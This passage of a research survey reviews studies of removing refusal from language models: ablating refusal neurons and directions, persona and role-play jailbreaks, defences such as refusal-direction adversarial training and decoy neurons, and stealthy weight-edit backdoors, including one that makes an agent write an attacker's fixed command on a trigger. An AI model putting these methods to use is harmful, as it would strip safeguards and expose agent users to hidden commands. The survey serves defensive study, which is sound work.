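where $c_n$ is how strongly its output vector favours refusing openings, and $\Delta a_n$ is the change in its activity between the two versions. If $c_n$ is 0.5 and the misspelling lowers the neuron's activity by 2, the neuron accounts for a fall of 1 in the gap.

In Qwen3-4B, the researchers set the output weights of the 50 most important neurons, 0.014% of the model's feed-forward neurons, to zero. This shrank the gap by 57% on 200 HarmBench prompts that were not used to select the neurons. Zeroing 50 random neurons changed it by 0.2%.

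The researchers then read the edited model's responses to 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench set. The format changed in 80% of cases, but only three answers complied, and all three contained disclaimers. In 296 cases, the model replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the act was illegal or unethical, and gave no help in carrying it out. The warnings persisted even after the researchers removed 500 neurons. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control superficial refusal phrasing, and that the model's underlying tendency to warn about harm is more robust.

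The count of three may be somewhat low, because another 96 answers were unclear and some of these began the requested article or story before changing course. Still, the edited model was much less compliant than those in the single-neuron experiment.

A shorter test in the same paper, which generated only 60 tokens per response, makes the 50 neurons look much more important. Of 14 prompts that the original model refused, 12 counted as having flipped to compliance. Warnings about the law don't begin like standard refusals, so the test may have counted some of them as compliance.

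The eleven refusal directions described earlier also affect how refusals are worded. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad et al., 2026) reports that the most common kind of refusal varied with the direction. One such kind cites the model's own inability to help.

### One neuron in a thousand

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) used a simpler rule. It compared each neuron's average activity on harmful and benign prompts and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences, about 460 in Llama-3.1-8B. It excluded neurons that were highly active on almost any prompt.

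They set these neurons to zero in eight chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and counted refusals on 100 JailbreakBench prompts by searching the responses for refusal phrases. The refusal rate fell from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 90% to 34% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5-3B. Average MMLU accuracy stayed within one point of the original.

The effect was much smaller on a stricter measure, in which a language model scored the answers with the StrongREJECT rubric. Scores rose by an average of 31% for the Qwen models and only 6% for the Llama models, even though the Llama models' refusal rates had fallen by 37 to 68 percentage points. Many of the Llama models' new answers probably contained no refusal phrase but offered little harmful help.

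The phrase counts are also hard to trust because they differ between experiments. The unedited Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of the prompts in one table and 43% in another. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to the number of prompts they used to select neurons, but that number can't affect an unedited model.

They say the refusal direction breaks down into fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, but they selected neurons by activity and didn't measure how much those neurons contribute to the direction. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that switching off this many neurons can greatly reduce refusal phrases.

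### What could reconcile the results

Differences between models can't explain the main conflict, because both the single-neuron and the 50-neuron experiments included Qwen3-4B. In that model, Kazemi and colleagues succeeded on 98% of requests according to Claude and 96% according to Llama Guard. But the same method can work better in some models than in others. Liu and colleagues' edit reduced the gap between refusing and compliant openings by 61% in Qwen3-4B in one comparison, 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment on Llama-2 in which switching off one attention head raised attack success from 4% to 64%, so refusal may depend on different kinds of component in different models.

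The selection methods probably account for part of the conflict. Liu and colleagues scored neurons by their direct effect on the first word, which favours neurons near the end of the network. All 50 neurons they selected were in the last fifth, where earlier layers may already have determined whether the model helps. Kazemi and colleagues also counted effects that pass through later layers, and their neuron in Qwen3-4B was in the first half. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It transplanted weights to see which ones transferred refusal, and found that feed-forward weights near the middle of the network mattered most in two model families.

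The strength of the intervention matters too. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a gentler test on ten models that process both images and text. They set candidate neurons to their average activity on safe prompts, which imitates a harmless request and avoids extreme values. In three rounds of searching, they found 48 to 130 neurons per model that affected refusals of harmful text. Changing all of them lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points. In a separate test, the unedited models refused between 79% and almost 100% of harmful text requests, so most refusals probably survived.

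Other neurons can take over when some are silenced, so Li and colleagues searched in rounds, silencing each group they found before looking for the next. Backup neurons could explain why a modest edit fails while a large constant push succeeds, since the push may overwhelm any compensation in later layers. But refusal remained even after Li and colleagues had looked for backups, which suggests that much of it lies outside the neurons they found.

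The judges make all these comparisons harder to interpret. Kazemi and colleagues did not search for refusal phrases, a method that would miss some refusals. For example, when asked for an article claiming that immigrants in America hardly pay taxes, Qwen3-14B wrote one that argued the opposite. The study's two judges would catch many such cases, but neither measured whether an answer would be useful to someone trying to cause harm.

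The most plausible explanation is that the late neurons mainly affect how a refusal is worded, while a strong intervention earlier in the network changes whether the model refuses. Testing both edits on Qwen3-4B with the same prompts and judges would show how much of the disagreement remains. None of the results establishes that a model's refusal is ordinarily located in one neuron.

Some of the relevant structure seems to exist before safety training. Kazemi and colleagues found that the neurons they studied already responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts in four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. *SafeEvo* (2026) identified circuits making up 0.74% of Llama-3-8B and 0.80% of Qwen2.5-7B before safety training. Those models already refused 48% and 35% of harmful requests, and switching off the circuits lowered both rates to zero. Herring and colleagues,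 by contrast, found that zeroing neurons in base models changed the content of answers but had no consistent effect on refusal, though few of their base models refused often enough for a drop to be visible.

### The Assistant Axis

Studies of refusal neurons don't show whether changing a model's persona also weakens its refusals. The broadest evidence on that question comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They also collected answers from each model in its normal character, the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be.

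For every role that a model fully adopted, the researchers averaged the activations over its answers to obtain a vector $\mu_j$. The Assistant Axis is the average for the normal character minus the average of the $R$ role vectors:

$$v = \mu_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\mu_j.$$

This direction was close to the one along which the roles differed most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Consultants and reviewers lay near the Assistant end, and bards and ghosts lay near the opposite end.

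Steering a model away from the Assistant end made it less likely to identify as an AI. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen". After steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues then tried persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a character. Steering towards the Assistant end substantially reduced the harmful answers. The models usually redirected the user to something harmless, and outright refusals rose only slightly. Steering away from the Assistant end increased harmful answers only slightly before text quality began to decline.

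Distance from the Assistant is therefore a risk factor for harmful answers, but it does not by itself determine whether a model refuses. In another test, a model first played a role and then received an unrelated harmful question. Its position on the axis during the first answer correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often roles led to harmful answers. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The choice of character also matters, since the demon was more harmful than the angel even though both lie at similar distances from the Assistant.

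To keep models near their normal character, the researchers set a minimum value $\tau$ for the component along the axis. With $v$ scaled to length one, they changed each activation vector $h$ to

$$h' = h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

If $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 2$, the vector (0.5, 4) becomes (2, 4), while (3, 4) is unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. However, users who run their own copies can leave out the capping. The three models were also dense transformers without reasoning, so the results may not carry over to the mixture-of-experts and reasoning models common in 2026.

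### How role-play affects refusal

A model that complies in character might have failed to notice that the request was harmful, or might have noticed without acting on it. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form and compared the model's activations, with and without role-play. They measured how much of the original difference $r$ survived in the role-play difference $\delta$ by

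$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

If $r = (2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0.5, 1)$, then $\rho = 1/4$, meaning that a quarter of the original signal remains.

Across three model families, the difference stayed strong on the words of the request but weakened at the tokens just before the answer. It was weaker there when role-play had overcome refusal than when the model still refused. Role-play therefore appeared to reduce the harm's influence on the answer, even though the models still appeared to detect it.

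Adding the missing difference back restored refusal, but on its own this is weak evidence about role-play, because the added vector resembles a refusal direction, and such directions can make models refuse even harmless requests. Chowdhury and colleagues found better evidence in Llama-3.1-8B that the role-play acted through selected components. When they replaced those components' outputs with ones recorded when part of the role-play was absent, the model's behaviour changed too.

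Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered two models towards a "compliant" persona. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. But only 42% of the steered Llama's answers counted as harmful compliance, while 56% were neither refusals nor harmful and were typically incoherent or off-topic.

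The compliant direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen (exact opposites would have −1). It was also nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, with cosine similarities of 0.10 and 0.13. Zhong and Li infer that persona acts in the later layers, after the model has determined that the request should be refused, and controls whether the refusal appears in the answer.

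The researchers' strongest-looking evidence for this is partly circular. Removing the persona direction restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, but they removed it immediately after adding it, which mostly cancelled the addition. The 85.9% refusal rate after removing it two layers later is more informative. They also extracted the direction by contrasting instructions to answer everything fully with instructions to withhold information or refuse, so it may represent willingness to answer more than any wider character.

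*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that the direction added by a role-play prompt pointed partly against the refusal direction in every non-transformer language model tested, but partly along it in the transformers' residual streams. In one non-transformer, strengthening refusal alone reduced the success rate of a role-play attack to 38.0%, suppressing the persona direction alone left it at 79.5%, and doing both reduced it to 17.5%. This suggests that persona and refusal are separate influences that a defender may need to address together.

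A malicious persona doesn't necessarily remove refusal either. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model trained to have an evil character. Jailbreaks that suited the character succeeded and strongly activated the evil persona direction. Direct malicious requests failed, and activation along that direction stayed near normal. An attacker who implants such a persona might still have to remove refusal separately.

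There is little evidence about whether persona and refusal share components. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this by applying their method to both sycophancy and safety. The sycophancy and safety directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.37 across nine models. But the researchers defined both directions by contrasts between opening words, such as "No" and "Yes" for sycophancy, so some of the similarity may come from vocabulary. None of these studies tested whether removing the three persona heads affects refusal, or whether changing a refusal neuron affects persona.

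### What persona findings add to removing refusal

Locating a persona has no demonstrated advantage over directional ablation for someone who already has the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kazemi and colleagues' directional ablation produced coherent answers without refusal to 96% of harmful requests. Zhong and Li's persona steering produced harmful answers to 42% of the harmful requests in their test. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but the persona method also left most answers incoherent or irrelevant, and it required generating and filtering about 200 additional answers for each side of the contrast.

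Knowing the persona heads doesn't change this comparison, since neither method requires finding where its direction comes from. People can also exploit a model's willingness to play characters through prompts, without access to the weights.

An attacker could target refusal neurons instead of using directional ablation, but the published results don't show that this works better. A supplier can easily save an edit that zeroes neurons, but tests of such edits found either little harmful compliance or much smaller gains in harmfulness than in phrase counts. Holding a single neuron constant would require a stored constant vector, and this method did the most damage to general knowledge. The version that preserved knowledge began by running the model on each prompt to measure the neuron's response, and an ordinary checkpoint can't add that step to the recipient's software.

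Persona directions might be more useful against a model whose developer has protected its refusal direction. Zhong and Li's compliant direction is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so deleting the refusal direction would remove only about 3% of the compliant direction's squared length in Llama and 8% in Qwen. A defence designed around the refusal direction might therefore leave the model open to attack through the compliant direction, but neither Zhong and Li nor the Assistant Axis researchers tested this on a model with such a defence.

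## Training models to keep refusing after such edits

Since 2024, researchers have tried to change models before release so that removing refusal either fails or leaves the model too damaged to be useful. Each defence assumes a particular kind of attacker, and its results depend heavily on whether it was tested against that attacker or a stronger one.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

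If a model's refusal direction is always intact during training, the training does not push the model to learn another way to refuse. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) therefore removes the direction during part of the training. Its method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and subtracts the direction from the activations on some of them, so the model has to recognise harm from other signals. ReFAT recomputes the direction every few steps, because training changes it, and also trains on harmless conversations to keep the model useful.

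Removing the direction while Llama-3-8B ran produced harmful answers to 53.3% of test requests before this training and 10.4% after it. The rate fell from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma-7B and from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral-7B. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left Llama at 50.8%, so almost all of its improvement came from training with the direction removed. In Gemma, ordinary training lowered the rate to 44.2%. Yu and colleagues did not test edits to the weights.

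Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computed one direction $r$ before training and removed it at random places:

$$h' = h - q\,m\,r\,r^{\top}h.$$

The switch $q$ is 0 or 1 for each layer, and $m$ is 0 or 1 for each token in that layer. If each switch is on half the time, the model unpredictably loses the direction in about a quarter of cases. The model was also trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening.

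In Xie and colleagues' main test, removing the direction from Llama-3-8B succeeded on 92.5% of harmful requests before this training and 0.2% after it. The rate fell from 78.9% to zero in Gemma-7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% in Llama-2-7B. Their reported 95% reduction, which Young repeats, covers several kinds of attack and doesn't describe the Llama-2-7B result. When Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, removal still succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B, and they found that the recomputed directions were unstable.

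Removing the direction more often also made the model too cautious. It refused 20.0% of harmless test requests with no removal, 28.5% at the chosen setting and 49.5% with constant removal. Xie and colleagues explicitly excluded fine-tuning attacks from their scope.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to several refusal mechanisms. Its method disables every mechanism found so far and trains the model to refuse without them, so the model should still refuse if an attacker removes one. The paper warns that repeated removal could damage harmless behaviour or teach the model to refuse everything.

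### Longer and more varied refusals

Many models refuse with the same few opening words, which may concentrate the refusal signal and make it easy to find. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on 4,289 longer refusals. Each response gave a neutral overview of the topic, then refused the request, then explained why. Another 5,711 ordinary examples helped preserve the models' usefulness.

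| Model | Original, before → after removal | Trained on long refusals, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The attack lowered these refusal rates by at most 9.1 percentage points in the retrained models, compared with 78 to 80 points in the original models. It also did more damage to the retrained models' general performance. The retrained Llama's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and only 89.1% of its answers remained coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other functions.

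The experiment doesn't include models trained on the same harmful requests with short refusals, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the refusals' length. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that extra refusal training can matter a good deal in some models and very little in others. The experiment also tested only an attack that removed a single direction.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied the openings themselves in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. Repetitive openings concentrated the training updates in a few directions, while varied ones could spread them out and make refusal harder to remove. Labunets measured the spread by stable rank, which is

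$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ (singular values) are the strengths of the changes along successive directions and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. Strengths of 3 and 1 give a stable rank of about 1.1, while two strengths of 3 give 2. This is direct evidence that the form of a refusal affects how many directions carry it, though only from one very small model.

### A decoy for the attacker to remove

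Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tried to distort the attacker's measurement instead of retraining the model. They rewrote a few feed-forward neurons that had little influence so that, on harmful prompts, these neurons output large decoy vectors at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares average activations then finds mostly the decoy.

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 along the refusal direction, and the decoy adds a difference of 10 at right angles to it. The attacker measures a difference of (2, 10), which gives a direction of about (0.20, 0.98). Removing that direction from a refusal signal of (2, 0) leaves (1.92, −0.38), so 96% of the signal along the refusal direction remains. But removing it from (2, 10) leaves nothing, so the decoy doesn't protect the refusal signal when the two occur together in those proportions.

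That may help explain why random decoys at right angles to the refusal direction did little to protect Llama-3-8B. They lowered the success rate of attacks that remove the direction only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues got the rate down to 1.8% by simulating the attack and adjusting the decoys until the attack hardly changed the model's answers. The success rate stayed below 10% in all six model families. Each adjustment run took about two minutes on one processor, compared with one to fifteen hours for the trained defences they tested.

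The defence assumes that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and has no copy from before the decoys were added. A developer can keep that copy private, but a company that hardens somebody else's public model can't withdraw the original. Access to the original made a large difference when Xie and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, a 2024 defence that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers, on Llama-3-8B. Removing a direction measured in the defended model succeeded on 1.2% of requests, compared with 48.0% for a direction measured in the original.

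Young also describes a 2026 defence by Mark Russinovich that lets the attacker remove refusal but makes the model give false answers to most hazardous requests. That defence works only if the attacker can't tell which answers are false.

### Resistance to further training

Tamper-resistant training assumes an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Kuo and colleagues describe two versions. The first, TAR, simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and then adjusts the original parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss of the model that results:

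$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model still prefers refusals to harmful answers, and the average covers different simulated attacks.

The second, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning destroy the model's usefulness. It minimises the cosine similarity between the gradients for harmful and harmless answers. A gradient gives the direction of parameter change that increases the error fastest. If the two gradients were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a step that improved harmful answers would make harmless ones worse.

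Kuo and colleagues tested these defences on Llama-3.1-8B. After harmful fine-tuning, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 76.6% of requests, the SEAM model to 73.4% and the TAR model to 50.4%. Removing the refusal direction was a more effective attack. It succeeded on 98% of requests against SEAM, 83% against TAR, and 87% and 79% against two other defences, compared with 99% against the undefended model. These results, which use the best of 96 edited versions for each request, are the source of Young's range of 79% to 98%.

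TAR looked much stronger in another experiment by Kuo and colleagues, where removal succeeded on only 26% to 62% of requests, depending on the benchmark. However, that TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU before the attack, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, so some of its resistance may reflect lost ability.

The researchers then trained models against simulated removal of the direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the success rate of removal from 99% to 65% but gave no protection against fine-tuning. When they combined this training with TAR, the success rate was 67% for removal and fell to 43.0% for fine-tuning. The 43.0% figure may not hold against a patient attacker. Zloczower and colleagues point out that tests of such defences usually fix the amount of harmful training, while an attacker with the weights can continue.

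### Does spreading refusal remove the weakness?

The attack on GLM-5.3-Flash showed that spreading refusal over more parameters doesn't stop directional ablation if those parameters all write along the same direction. To make a model resist this attack, training has to spread refusal over more directions or make the refusal direction hard to separate from useful abilities.

Adversarial training, which trains a model against attacks, doesn't necessarily do either. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a seven-billion-parameter model trained on prompts that an algorithm kept adjusting to defeat its refusals, in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*. The best place to control refusal moved from a late layer to an early one, but refusal remained low-dimensional, as Young notes. An attacker who looked only in the late layer might conclude that the defence had worked. When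 Yu and colleagues tested the same kind of training on Llama-3-8B, removing the refusal direction still succeeded on 43.9% of requests, compared with 53.3% before the training.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined training that perturbs a model's activations instead of its prompts. In Llama-2-7B, this training distributed refusal more widely, and the model resisted the removal of refusal better than two models trained differently. But the refusal direction measured in this model was also the most effective for attacking all three.

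Muhamed and colleagues provide the broadest test of whether hardening survives a change of attack. In their repeated attack, the attacker removes a direction, measures what remains and tries again, for up to eight rounds. In another attack, an automated tool searches through 200 edits to the weights. The table gives the highest success rate from each on Llama-3-8B, along with the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered before any attack:

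| Defence | One removal | Repeated removal | Weight search | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | Not reported | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 75% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% | 1.3% | 98.4% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 65% | 18.0% | 91.6% |

The decoy result for repeated removal comes from a version built to resist more directions. Even so, repeated removal succeeded more than half the time against every defence in the table. It also made the models worse. The conversation score of the model trained with RepBend, which teaches a model to reshape its internal representations, fell from 7.69 out of 10 before the attack to 6.17 after eight rounds.

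ReFAT's low rate after one removal is misleading, because the attack also reduced the model's conversation score from 7.37 to 2.46. Many requests may have gone unanswered because the model could no longer write properly. This damage still hinders an attacker, but it isn't evidence that the model learned a second way to refuse. ReFAT offered almost no protection against the weight search.

RepBend's 1.3% under the weight search is the best result for spreading refusal by training. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training distributes refusal across many parameters, while their decoys are easier to locate. However, RepBend did not work reliably in other models. In Mistral-7B, one method of removing refusal still succeeded on 81.0% of requests, although the researchers tried only a few training settings.

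Measurements of the same defence can also vary widely. After the direction was removed once from Llama-3-8B models trained with activation-based adversarial training, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time in Muhamed and colleagues' tests, 45.0% in Yu and colleagues' and 91.0% in Xie and colleagues'. The model with the lowest figure answered only 20.8% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so excessive refusal probably explains part of its low rate. The studies also used different prompts, judges and ways of removing the direction.

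On this evidence, hardening makes refusal removal take more attempts and damage the model more, but it doesn't eliminate the weakness. Young warns that defences built around estimating a direction may lose value once attackers stop relying on one, as ARA already allows. The weight search in the table still removed directions, so it doesn't test this. Hardening can stop someone who runs a simple public tool once, but an attacker can instead fine-tune a small model to stop refusing for a few cents.

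### Hardening a persona

The defences in Young's survey are meant either to preserve refusal or to make harmful answers harder to obtain without it. None is designed to protect a persona, but the survey is about removing refusal, so someone may have tried to build such a defence. Anthropic's method of adding a persona vector during training comes close because it limits unwanted changes in character, but it works only if whoever trains the model chooses to use it. Similarly, capping activations along the Assistant Axis works only if whoever runs the model keeps the cap in place.

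A developer could adapt the methods above by pushing a model towards a malicious persona during training while teaching it to answer normally. The model would need to resist malicious personas but still play the harmless characters users want. Distance from the normal Assistant character wouldn't be enough to tell the two apart, since Lu and colleagues found the angel and the demon at similar distances from it.

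## Hidden backdoors made by editing a few weights

A backdoor, unlike an always-on edit, has to activate on its trigger and stay dormant otherwise. It also must not damage the model's other abilities, or recipients will have a reason to inspect the model more closely.

Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, express the first two demands as conditions on a weight change $\Delta$:

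$$\Delta k_t = \alpha z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta k_0 = 0.$$

Here $k_t$ is the input that an output projection receives on the trigger, $k_0$ stands for its inputs on ordinary text, and $\alpha z$ is the vector the attacker wants to add. An edit can satisfy the second condition only if the inputs from ordinary text leave part of the input space unused. This unused part is called the null space.

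Suppose ordinary text always produces multiples of (1, 0), and the trigger produces (1, 1). The change

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

adds (3, 0) on the trigger and nothing on ordinary text. But if some text outside the attacker's sample produces (1, 0.2), the edit adds (0.6, 0), a fifth of the full effect. The guarantee covers only the sampled inputs, and real activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction. A good test of a backdoor therefore includes inputs that resemble the trigger as well as ordinary ones.

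### From edited facts to triggers

Researchers developed this kind of edit to correct facts. ROME, a method from 2022, treats a feed-forward block as a memory that returns a stored value for each input pattern. It identifies the weights that matter most for recalling a fact, then makes a rank-one change to them that replaces the fact. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how others turned such edits into attacks. In 2023, Mithril Security used one to make GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, state a chosen falsehood. It uploaded the model to Hugging Face and showed that it still scored normally on standard benchmarks. This demonstration, PoisonGPT, used no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about that fact would get the false answer.

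BadEdit, published in 2024, treated a backdoor as a fact to edit into the model, with the trigger as the input pattern and the attacker's output as the stored value. Researchers had already planted backdoors in image classifiers by changing weights directly. Doing this in language models is harder because an attacker usually wants a long answer rather than a single label.

Several later methods used the trigger to make the model begin with an agreeable word, so that it wouldn't refuse. The model often agreed and then avoided the request. When Yin and colleagues tested one such method, JailbreakEdit, on Llama-3-8B, about 56% of triggered answers began compliantly but only 26.7% were harmful. The 50 refusal neurons similarly changed the wording of a refusal more than its substance.

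### A compliance direction behind a trigger

Yin and colleagues' own method, SteerEdit, appeared in April 2026. It uses the difference in mean activations between harmless and harmful prompts to get a direction from refusal towards compliance. It then edits feed-forward output matrices so that the trigger adds this direction and ordinary text does not, which builds activation steering into the checkpoint.

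The researchers compared SteerEdit with a backdoor planted by fine-tuning. The table shows the share of harmful StrongREJECT requests that each model answered, with and without the trigger. The last column shows how much of the original model's score the edited models kept, averaged over tests of conversation, truthfulness and mathematics.

| Model | Unedited, with / without | Fine-tuned, with / without | SteerEdit, with / without | Ability kept, fine-tuned / SteerEdit |
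|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% / 0.3% | 41.0% / 0.4% | 60.0% / 1.0% | 86.7% / 97.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0% / 1.4% | 44.7% / 0.1% | 53.5% / 2.3% | 81.2% / 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9% / 4.9% | 51.6% / 0.8% | 45.7% / 6.3% | 92.2% / 97.2% |

SteerEdit did less damage than fine-tuning in all three models and was more effective in two. But the fine-tuned backdoors were better hidden, because those models answered fewer harmful requests without the trigger. On some other prompts, SteerEdit's backdoor was also more active without the trigger. For example, the edited Llama-3-8B answered 25.4% of another set of harmful requests without the trigger, while the unedited model answered 17.8%.

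The second condition accounts for most of the concealment. When Yin et al. dropped it, Llama-3-8B answered 63.7% of harmful requests without the trigger and kept only 61.2% of its ability. Plain directional ablation raised harmful answers to more than 80% with or without the trigger and kept 56.0% of the model's ability. Arditi et al. and Young found much smaller losses from ablation, so SteerEdit's advantage in preserving ability would probably be smaller against a well-made abliterated model.

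SteerEdit performed stably with as few as 16 sample prompts, so an attacker needs little data. The researchers tested it only on three models of seven or eight billion parameters and with a simple kind of trigger, but they scored complete generated answers, not just the opening words.

SteerEdit is the closest link between steering research and backdoor research, but it takes a direction from steering and doesn't look for the heads or neurons that normally produce refusal. *SAFETYEDIT* (2026), a later jailbreak backdoor that uses sparse internal targets, may come closer to localization. It cites the code released with the single-neuron refusal experiments, although the citation doesn't show that the backdoor uses those neurons.

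### Rewriting spare neurons

Microsoft's Lazarus attack, which Zeng and colleagues published in November 2026, targets agents, meaning models connected to software that carries out the commands they write. The attack is designed to make the model write one fixed command when the trigger appears in the user's request or in text the agent encounters while working, rather than to change how the model responds to harmful requests. A short command can do a lot of harm if the agent has broad permissions.

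The attack uses dormant neurons, which Zeng and colleagues define as neurons whose removal barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. It rewrites about one neuron for each token of the command. Each neuron responds to the trigger together with the part of the command already generated, and makes the command's next token more likely.

Models have plenty of neurons to spare. In two of the three models tested, Zeng and colleagues could switch off 128 neurons in one block while the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions had moved, stayed below 0.001. A standard inequality turns this into a limit on the change in next-token probabilities:

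$$\text{average total shift} \le \sqrt{\frac{0.001}{2}} \approx 0.022.$$

On average, then, at most about 2.2% of the probability moved from some tokens to others.

In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, the researchers rewrote seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the block. They fitted the edit on 23 examples, only seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to attack: editing six neurons succeeded 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393.

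The command never appeared in test sessions that had no trigger. The 8B model had more than 2,100 such sessions for each kind of trigger, so the command is unlikely to appear in more than about 0.14% of trigger-free sessions with similar text. The result is weaker evidence for text unlike the test sessions.

The researchers measured these success rates on recorded sessions, supplying the correct earlier tokens as the model predicted each token of the command. A model that always picks its most likely token would write the same command from the same starting point. But in real use, the model may choose tokens at random, the trigger may appear in a different setting, or the agent's software may reject what the model writes. Zeng and colleagues also checked free generation on the 8B model, but they say that tests in which triggered models act freely are still needed to show whether the findings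 extend to complete attacks.

Formatting alone can make a large difference. Different agent programs expect commands in different forms. One shared edit to Qwen3.6-27B produced the exact form in 26% and 75% of cases for two programs it was fitted on, and in 40% of cases for a third it was not fitted on.

The edits weakened other abilities only slightly. The original Qwen3.6-27B solved 61.7% of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and its two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On a test of 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. Each model had one attempt per task, so the four-task difference could easily be due to chance.

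All three models were dense transformers. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier attack on mixture-of-experts models, BadMoE, which plants a backdoor in experts that rarely receive tokens.

### A very small edit with mixed results

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports an even smaller change. Tanveer's system, Neural Sentinel, uses gradients to choose which weights to alter. In five and a half minutes, it changed about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights in Microsoft's Phi-2, or about 0.0002%. The trigger then made the model produce a short, harmless marker.

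On eight reference prompts, the edited Phi-2 ranked the same next token first as the original model at every position, and its probabilities barely changed. Eight prompts are far too few to show that the model behaves normally on other inputs, and Tanveer doesn't claim that they show this.

Phi-2 was also the best case among the 18 checkpoints Tanveer tried, which had between 124 million and 31 billion parameters. Eight produced the exact marker at the standard edit strength, two more did so with stronger edits, and Gemma-2-2B did so with only some triggers. Most models were tried only once, and several attempts were incomplete, so the failures don't show that a model is resistant. Of six edited models checked for side effects, only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit. Phi-4-mini produced the marker, but its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on the reference prompts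 rose from 33 to almost 10,900.

Longer outputs were harder to plant. Tanveer tried to make ten models write a structured request to use a tool, and three produced it exactly. Phi-2 failed to do so even after 10,000 steps, so the 0.0002% figure applies only to the short marker. None of these tests showed software carrying out a request. The edit to Phi-2 was also fragile, because rounding the model's weights to simulate 8-bit storage stopped the exact marker from appearing.

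### Backdoors designed by language models

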